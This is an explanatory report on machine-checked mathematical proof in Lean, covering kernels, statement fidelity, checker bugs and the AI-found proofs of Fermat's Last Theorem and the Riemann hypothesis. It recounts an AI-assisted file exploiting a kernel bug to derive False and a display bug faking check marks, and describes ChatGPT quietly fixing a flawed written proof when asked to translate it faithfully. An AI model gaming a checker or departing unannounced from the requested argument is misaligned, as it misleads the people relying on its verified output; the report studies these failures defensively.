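# Verification and Understanding in Mathematics: What Machine-Checked Proofs Tell Us and What They Leave Out

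## What are formal proof, knowledge and understanding?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from others that its readers already accept. Since Greek antiquity, mathematicians have written proofs in ordinary language, with the help of symbols and diagrams, and other mathematicians have read them to check that they are correct. Since the late 1960s, computer scientists have also built programs that can check proofs once someone has rewritten them in an artificial language. For decades this rewriting was slow work for specialists, but in 2026 AI systems began to do it on a large scale. A person can now have excellent reason to believe a theorem without any idea why it holds. Describing what such a person has or lacks requires terms from logic and from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

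### Written and formal proofs

Mathematicians use the word "proof" for two things. A *written proof* is in ordinary mathematical prose, meant for people to read, and skips steps that its author expects the reader to fill in. A *formal proof* is in a fixed formal language, and every step follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in principle check a formal proof by hand. In practice, the number of steps usually makes a computer necessary.

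*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of formal proof that is about a century old and goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, each of which either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements by one rule, modus ponens. This rule allows B to be added to the list if A and "A implies B" are already on it. A statement is provable if some such list ends with it. The definition does not depend on what the statements mean or whether anyone finds the list convincing. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article with proofs in this strict form.

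Most systems in use today have more rules than Hilbert's one, which shortens the proofs. Two of them govern the word "and", for which logicians write ∧. And-elimination permits the step from "A ∧ B" to A, or to B. And-introduction permits the step from A and B, established separately, to "A ∧ B". With these rules, four lines suffice to show that "q and p" follows from "p and q", whatever the statements p and q may be:

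1. p ∧ q (assumption)
2. p (from line 1, by and-elimination)
3. q (from line 1, by and-elimination)
4. q ∧ p (from lines 3 and 2, by and-introduction)

Although nobody doubts the result, the example is useful because checking the proof requires no judgment. Someone who did not know what "and" means could still confirm each line by comparing it with the pattern of its rule.

Formal proofs in ordinary algebra have the same form but are longer. Watkins (2025), in *Maths in a Minute*, works through a formal proof that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for whole numbers. Each step cites a named fact, such as x × y = y × x, which the proof uses to turn ba into ab. Another step only moves a pair of brackets. Most people who learned this identity at school never noticed either step, and steps like these make up most of the difference between a written proof and a formal one.

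### Proof assistants

A *proof assistant* is software that lets people or AI systems write formal statements and proofs, and checks them. There are many, including Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is not an AI system, although AI systems can write in its language.

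Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) describes how a user proves a theorem in Lean. The user imports definitions and earlier theorems from a library, states the new theorem, writes a proof, and has Lean check it. Small programs called tactics fill in routine steps, so the user does not have to write out every line.

A proof assistant checks a proof more strictly than any human reader would. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compares it to a pedantic student who interrupts a lecture at every step to ask why it is true. Watkins (2025) illustrates this in *Proof assistants* with a small theorem: if a natural number is prime and larger than 3, its square is one more than a multiple of 24. A lecturer would apply this to 43 without comment (43² = 1849 = 77 × 24 + 1), but in a proof assistant the author must also prove that 43 is a natural number, larger than 3 and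 prime.

A proof assistant's *kernel* decides whether each step of a proof is valid. Lean converts whatever the user and the tactics produce into an expression in a small core language and passes it to the kernel. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks such expressions, so an error in a tactic does not endanger the result, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof the tactic produces. Designers keep the kernel small so that people have little code to trust. *What is the kernel?* explains that anyone who wants to believe a result can ignore how the proof was found and rely on the kernel alone.

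The four-line proof above shows how the kernel reaches its verdict. In Lean it fits into one command:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Every expression in Lean has a type, much as 3 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Here h is an assumed proof of p ∧ q. And.right h then has type q, And.left h has type p, and And.intro combines the two, in that order, into an object of type q ∧ p. The kernel works out this type, checks that it matches the statement, and accepts the proof. If the two pieces were in the other order, the type would be p ∧ q, and Lean would return an error. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, with no intermediate verdict such as "probably right" or "right apart from a small gap".

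In the same command, everything before the sign := is the *statement* of the theorem, and everything after it is the *proof*. Mathematicians often call both together "the theorem", but the difference matters with a proof assistant, because Lean will accept a statement as well-formed even if it has no proof and is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line attempt to write this in Lean lets a, b and c range over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The formal statement is then false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it still compiles. No proof of it could pass the kernel, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would let a proof through. The match between a formal statement and the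 claim that mathematicians mean by it is called *statement fidelity*, and the kernel does not check it.

People do check it for the material in *Mathlib*, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the library in 2017. By October 2026, Hales reports, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), it covers most of an undergraduate degree in mathematics and a good part of graduate study. Anyone writing a new proof can cite the library's theorems instead of proving them again. Human experts review every contribution; Rothgang counts 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept new material. A program has already checked the proofs, so people review the library mainly for its definitions. If its definition of a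 prime number were wrong, the kernel could still accept every theorem about primes, but those theorems would be about something else.

This procedure does not depend on who writes the proof. An AI system can start from a bare statement, or from a written proof that it translates into formal language (*autoformalisation*). It writes a candidate proof and submits it to Lean. If Lean returns an error, the system uses the error message to revise the candidate and resubmits it, repeating this until the kernel accepts a proof or the system stops. For a large theorem, the system first divides the work into many smaller statements. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, each intermediate statement went into a shared graph, followed by its proof once that had passed the check. The finished work contains 29,511 theorems. Failed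 attempts use computing time but do not weaken the final proof, because they are not part of it.

### Knowledge and true opinion

Learning that a proof has passed a machine check may give someone knowledge. Discussions of knowledge usually begin by distinguishing it from true belief, a distinction that Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, calls central to Western epistemology. It comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno*, where the example is mathematical.

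Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy, who has never studied geometry, for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy first proposes doubling the side, which gives four times the area. He then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet instead of the eight he needs. Under further questioning, he finds the right answer, which is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates says that the boy now has true opinions about the theorem but would come to know it only if someone asked him the same things many times and in many ways.

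Later in the dialogue Socrates asks why the difference should matter. A guide who merely has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the road. He answers that true opinions do not stay put, and compares them to the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them down. A true opinion becomes knowledge when its holder ties it down by working out why it is true.

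Later philosophers turned this thought into the traditional definition of knowledge as *justified true belief*, which says that a person knows a claim if they believe it, it is true, and they have adequate grounds for believing it. Someone who believes that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime only because it looks prime has a true belief but lacks adequate grounds. Someone who believes a theorem because it appeared in a respected journal has grounds, but does not know the theorem if an undetected sign error has made it false. In Gettier cases, a justified belief is true only by luck and so seems not to be knowledge, but the traditional definition is still a useful first one.

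The modern condition is also weaker than Plato's. Socrates wanted the believer to work out *why* the opinion is true, so some scholars prefer to translate *epistēmē*, his word for knowledge, as "understanding". The traditional analysis requires only adequate grounds, which need not explain anything. For example, a reliable calculator gives its user good grounds for believing that 7,919 × 6,841 is 54,173,879, but no insight into the arithmetic.

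Grounds can also rest on the word of another person or source, and these are called *testimony*. Although anyone can in principle work through a proof, in practice no researcher can verify every result that new work depends on. Mathematicians therefore rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes. Someone who reads that a theorem has passed Lean, but does not run the check, also relies on testimony.

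### Understanding and theory

In this report, *understanding* means grasping why a result holds, as shown by the ability to explain, adapt and extend the argument. The emphasis on ability follows Avigad, who observes that a teacher asked what it means to say a student understands complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply.

Two pupils may both correctly believe the theorem in the *Meno* that the square on a square's diagonal has twice the original area. One may only remember it, while the other understands it and can explain why it is true: the diagonal cuts the original square into two equal triangles, and the square on the diagonal consists of four triangles of the same size. The second pupil can probably also adapt the idea, for example by joining the midpoints of a square's sides to get a square of half the area. Checking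 each step of a proof does not guarantee this ability. Avigad notes that mathematicians often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. Understanding also comes in degrees, unlike formal verification, which a proof either passes or fails.

Mathematicians rarely come to understand one theorem in isolation. A *theory* is an organised body of definitions, theorems and methods that explains many results together. For example, nineteenth-century mathematicians noticed that arguments about equations, whole numbers and geometric figures shared a common structure. They defined this structure, calling it a group, and could then prove facts about all these cases at once. Avigad describes a theory more broadly, as a collection of definitions, theorems and proofs. Mathlib would fit that description, and so would a very large file of machine-written lemmas in no helpful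 order. The definition above also requires the parts to be arranged so that they explain something.

Suppose that Lean accepts a proof and that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. The theorem is true, and people who learn of the check have strong grounds to believe it, so all three conditions of the traditional analysis seem to hold. Yet Lean's verdict would be the same for a short proof that any student could follow as for one that no person has ever followed. Its kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, and in the words of Lean's textbook, proofs of a statement *p* "carry no information beyond the fact that p is true". In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, while they still looked forward to work that would explain the proof's ideas (*Lean verification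 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The puzzle is that a check can give people what they need for knowledge, on the traditional account, without giving them any explanation.

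## What does a proof assistant establish when it accepts a proof?

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that a certain expression has a certain type. People usually want to conclude from this that a theorem of ordinary mathematics is true, which is a stronger claim. On the blog Xena in November 2026, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions that someone has to answer before that conclusion is safe. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly the formal statement? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

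Buzzard wrote the list with AI-written code in mind, a month after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many with Lean files. He was responding to two opposite reactions to such files. Some people assume that a paper with Lean code must be correct, because that is how Lean works. Others argue that the check means little, because Lean has had a serious bug and AI systems look for shortcuts. Buzzard thinks the truth lies between these views, and that people can find out where by testing each point separately.

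### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard's example of poor statement fidelity, the two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, is equivalent to this:

```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and for them Fermat's Last Theorem says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n > 2. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so the same statement has infinitely many counterexamples, since 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ for every b. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes this. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes the statement that Anthropic's formalisation proved, which includes the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c.

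Buzzard's misstatement would do little damage, because a serious attempt to prove it would reveal the error. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone repairing the statement types a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is less than 0, so no numbers meet the theorem's conditions and it is vacuously true. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, and a hurried reader would mistake the result for Fermat's Last Theorem. This is why Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

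Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls. One of its statements bounds the density of a packing inside a large ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c is a constant. The intended claim was that a single c works for every packing, but a critic found that the version in the project's plan let c depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and a kernel can accept a proof of either. Both imply that no packing has a limiting density above π/√18, but the plan's weaker version leaves open how quickly a given packing approaches that limit.

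Miranda is nonetheless optimistic about how much work is left for people. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement is one line. A person needs to check only that this line matches the theorem, because the kernel checks the proof. This works well when the statement uses familiar notions that Mathlib already defines. Otherwise, someone has to read the definitions too.

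The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of algebraic equations, shows how much reading that can involve. A contributor proposed a formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures, a collection that Google DeepMind maintains. According to Buzzard, the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library does not yet contain several of the notions involved.

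The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty, although this theorem does have a formal proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file containing the theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other files. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, because they contain the definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

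That is evidence against only some mistakes. A wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably describe a different group or none. The true group would then be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But an error might also make the list too broad. If a careless definition let every finite simple group into one of the infinite families, the theorem would be easy to prove and have almost no content. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

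Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program will ever be able to check whether a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. They trace the argument to the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 critique of program verification. Before a machine could compare the two, someone would have to put Q into formal language, say as S′. But then someone must check whether S′ expresses Q, which is the original problem again. The regress ends only when a person judges that some formal statement means what mathematicians mean.

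The regress argument shows that a formal derivation cannot settle fidelity by itself, but the judgment that remains may be small. A machine can prove that a newly defined group has the known number of elements, or that two people's definitions are equivalent, and an error would have to pass all such tests to go unnoticed. The argument also doesn't show that only a human can make the remaining judgment. An AI system that compares a Lean definition with the textbooks is also judging informally, and its opinion is fallible evidence of the same general kind as an expert's. The regress gives no reason to prefer the expert, though there may be good reasons to do so.

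### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means having Lean check every definition and proof in its files, in order. Until this finishes without an error, the proofs are unconfirmed. A short file takes seconds, but Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Buzzard's own computer soon ran out of memory trying to compile it, and Buzzard told Anthropic that nothing could be claimed about the code until it compiled. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough to compile the project.

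Successful compilation is not conclusive evidence that a proof is complete and correct. Lean lets an author write the word `sorry` in place of a proof, and the file still compiles, with a warning. Compiling also runs programs that the author has put in the files, and these could interfere with Lean itself during the check. Buzzard used a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete the user's files.

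A proof assistant can also display success for an invalid proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a Lean bug that the security company Trail of Bits found with the help of an AI model. A low-level function for extracting part of a text mishandled extremely large positions. Trail of Bits used the bug to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The bug was outside the kernel's logic and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It was simple to fix, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single program's report of its own results.

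### Does it prove exactly that statement?

Someone may have read a formal statement with care and compiled the project, and the project may still prove something else. Lean allows authors to introduce their own definitions and notation, so a familiar name at the end of a long project need not have its usual meaning. The following lines compile:

```
namespace Demo
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
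theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The last line proves only the statement True, which needs no argument, but it looks like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the line above it gives True that name. Anyone can spot the false definition in three lines, but it could be anywhere in a project of several million lines.

A tool called Comparator addresses this problem by comparing two files. The challenge file contains the statement that people have agreed on, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and imports only libraries that they trust. The solution file contains the project's proof. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a successful comparison guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. This guarantee assumes, among other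 things, that the sandbox around the solution works and that the kernel is correct. If the user also enables an independent checker called nanoda, only one of the two, nanoda or Lean's kernel, needs to be correct.

The list of axioms matters because an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one step. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets equivalent objects count as the same object, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any nonempty collection. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and a hidden `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom.

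### Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false, but the proof was worthless because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file, which AI had helped to produce, contained no `sorry`. The kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

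Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, which has no proof in a sound system (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). In logic, anything follows from False, so a kernel that accepts such a proof will accept a proof of any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

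The error lay in how the kernel handled inductive types. An author defines such a type by listing the ways to build its objects. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because the type "tree" appears inside another type, "list of trees". The kernel replaces the inner type with an auxiliary type it generates. If the inner type had a phantom parameter, which is one that plays no part in building the type's objects, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. The kernel could therefore accept an expression that broke the type rules, and Kumar's file used such an expression to derive False.

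Nobody would have met this bug by writing ordinary Lean, because the part of Lean that reads a user's text checks those parameters and would have reported the error. Kumar's file bypassed this check by using a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested that Lean should forbid such programs, but de Moura disagrees because the kernel must be able to reject a faulty definition from any source. Even with a ban, someone determined to cheat could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory.

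nanoda did check the place that the kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug of its own. It failed to verify the name of a type in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and Bailey had fixed it a week before the kernel bug came to light, but the nanoda that accepted Kumar's file was an older version. The file put an expression that old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where Lean's kernel did not look. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot exclude that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

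De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date, since a false proof needed a different bug in each. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. Paulson thinks the deeper fault is that Lean's kernel contains too much. Systems such as HOL Light build inductive types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step.

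Paulson's point about kernel size is strong, since the bug was in machinery that HOL Light's kernel does not contain. Later evidence weakened the point about independent checkers. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to search for further mistakes in Lean's kernel and had found several. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This shows that two separately written kernels tend to fail in different places, but because the bugs came from a deliberate search, it does not show a checker stopping a false theorem that someone had put forward in earnest.

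Checking a proof with a second kernel protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate exploits. An accidental error is very unlikely to trigger a different bug in each kernel, but someone looking for bugs can combine them on purpose. According to Lean's release note, the bug discussed here made such a combination possible because an author could choose what to put in the unchecked place, and Comparator alone did not stop it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

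Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, nevertheless thought that more checkers would not be enough and that Lean needed one that had been proved reliable. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that, according to the proof, whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type is a set, and each object of the type is a member of that set. False is the empty set, so a proof of False would be a member of a set that has no members, and con-leche can never accept one. This rules out mistakes like the one Kumar exploited, as well as a contradiction in Lean's logic itself.

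The guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. Even a correct program can give wrong results if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Compiler errors would now have to occur in both languages to make both programs give wrong results.

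Since October 2026 Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all. The command does not yet suit the largest projects. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and plans for libraries of over a billion. He expects that external checkers will need a way to recheck only what has changed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People used all of these methods on the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function's behaviour carries information about the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the "trivial" zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all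 its other zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean project of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had decided against posting it. Anyone who wanted to check whether the proof was right therefore had only the code.

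The formal statement was the easiest part to settle, because Alpöge's project used a definition already in Mathlib rather than its own. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The trivial zeros are written as −2(n + 1) because natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the list begins at −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because mathematicians leave zeta undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The condition ensures that the arbitrary value Mathlib assigns at 1 cannot affect the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition before anyone had a proof, so nobody had shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument.

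Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. He used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the text-handling bug that Ilunga describes, so his result alone would have been weak evidence. But dozens of people compiled the project, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they all obtained the same exported proof. The export is a single file of plain data, about 62 gigabytes, that contains the proof's logical content and none of the author's programs, so a separate checker can read it without running any code from the project.

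Members of the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, to confirm that the project proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche both matched the statement in that file to the one Alpöge's project proves. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files the project uses with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, which rules out an altered library. The project's main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

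For the validity of the proof itself, Sutherland recorded these results by 22:05 UTC on the first day:

| Checker | Language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel (a second pass over each file) | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
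| con-leche (latest version) | Lean | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron (older versions, packaged with Lean) | Lean, Rust | Gave no verdict, because they did not support one type in the proof |

The official kernel was still checking the exported file. By the following afternoon it too had finished, and the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement that certified the proof and answered each of Buzzard's questions. The statement lists con-ron and several other programs among the checkers of the export. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a full set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, also without errors. The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis, while Rubinstein also covers the project's other four theorems and explains why the Lean statements express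 GRH.

Claude helped to find the proof and also to check it. It wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But Sutherland and Rubinstein published their files and instructions so that anyone can repeat the runs, and many people had compiled the project for themselves. The official kernel and nanoda do not come from Claude. The case for the proof therefore avoids the serious weakness of relying on Claude's word. For the Riemann hypothesis to be unproved, either several programs by different authors would have to fail on the same proof, or Mathlib's definition would have to contain an error that its reviewers and every later reader had missed, and neither is a realistic possibility.

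### Valid derivation, faithful statement, significance

Kallel and El Louadi sort what people mean by "verified" into three layers. The first is valid derivation, meaning that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules. The second is representational fidelity, their term for a faithful statement. The third is significance, which includes whether the result is new and whether it matters to its field. Three of Buzzard's questions, about compiling, matching and kernel bugs, belong to valid derivation, and machines can now answer them almost completely. The remaining one belongs to fidelity, and none concerns significance. Lean would certify a new and useless identity between large numbers as readily as the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody needed to ask whether the hypothesis was significant, since it carried a million-dollar prize (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem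 in maths*) and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years.

Kallel and El Louadi also measure how much of a formal proof a person still has to read. They use ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, not the Riemann proof. OpenAI had put the theorem statements in separate files from the proofs. The ten proof files contain 21,581,745 bytes and the twelve statement files contain 56,901, so the proofs are 379 times as long as the statements. On this measure, a person needs to read about a quarter of one per cent of the code.

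Size in bytes is a poor guide to the effort of checking a statement, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. The twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, even though each file imports Mathlib. One statement about lattices, the regular grids of points used in cryptography, comes with 40, including its own version of the complexity class NP. Anyone checking it must compare each one with the standard notion. The statement of the Riemann proof takes up a few lines against 17 million, a far more extreme ratio, but people could approve it in a day because those lines rest on definitions that experts had already examined. If Alpöge's project had defined its own zeta function, checking the statement would have taken much longer, though the ratio would barely have changed.

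For this reason, Kallel and El Louadi may be too pessimistic when they say that checking fidelity takes roughly the same effort for each new result. The effort falls whenever a result uses definitions that people have already checked, and Kallel and El Louadi themselves recommend using library definitions wherever possible. Their more worrying point is that once a machine checks the lines of a proof, nobody reads them. Someone who works through a written proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and will often notice that a statement is odd. Without such a reader, someone has to check the statement as a separate job, and there may be nobody willing to do it.

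For example, one of the ten August results was a counterexample that OpenAI's model produced to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and certain algebras built from them. Within a day a critic objected that the groups lack a property the conjecture requires, and others disputed the criticism. A valid formal proof does establish that suitable groups have this property, because the formal statement includes it and, by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, defines it in the standard way. They therefore concede too much to the critic when they treat this as a question the kernel could not settle. The remaining doubt is about the statement's other definitions, including a local version of the algebras. The statement is 223 lines long, and they estimate that the right person could read it in an afternoon, though a full judgment might take days. Four weeks after the release,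 they could find no public sign that any specialist had done it.

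## Does a checked formal proof confirm the written proof beside it?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as code with only a short note. OpenAI published its own 2026 results as papers, and put Lean files beside some of them. Lean's acceptance of those files does not show that the paper is right, because Lean checks only the files. It confirms that the formal statement has a formal proof, but the argument in the paper may be a different one, or may contain a mistake.

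### Two small examples

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this happens with two theorems that a reader can check by hand. For each, they gave ChatGPT (running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model) a written proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean code that compiles.

One theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. According to the written proof, p has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) = 1. The claim about the factors is also false, because x − 1 is negative when x < 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the theorem follows because a square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

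ChatGPT found the right factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof. A proof of this kind takes only a few lines:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` confirms the factorisation in the Lean file by expanding both sides. A faithful translation would have kept the factorisation from the written proof. `ring` would then have failed, and Lean would have rejected the file, exposing the mistake. ChatGPT repaired the factorisation instead, so Lean accepted an argument that the user had not made.

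The other theorem is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative if A is a symmetric matrix. A symmetric matrix here is a square table of real numbers in which the entry aᵢⱼ always equals aⱼᵢ. The written proof rotates the coordinate axes until A has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This leaves the trace of A² unchanged, so it equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and writes the trace as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which by symmetry is the sum of all the squared entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

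Both arguments are correct. But the written proof relies on the theorem that every real symmetric matrix can be diagonalized by a rotation, and the Lean proof never uses that theorem. Checking the Lean proof therefore doesn't show whether the rotation step in the written proof is sound.

Bastounis and colleagues trace both results to the way AI systems revise a formal proof until Lean accepts it. No step in this process compares the formal proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by departing from the written proof. Translating every definition, statement and argument without changing its meaning is a different and much harder task, although people call both autoformalisation.

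### Matching the theorem and tracking the proof

In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) say that a formal proof corresponds to a written one if it meets two conditions. It must adequately represent the original theorem, which is roughly the requirement of statement fidelity, and its steps must *track* those of the original proof. To track the original, each written step must map to one or more formal steps, and where one written step depends on another, the formal steps must preserve that dependence. The formal proof may still reorder the steps or break them into smaller ones.

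A formal proof can represent a theorem correctly without following the written argument, as ChatGPT's proof about the trace does. The reverse can also happen. An early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, followed the written proof, but no number met its definition of "prime", so the formal theorem applied to no numbers.

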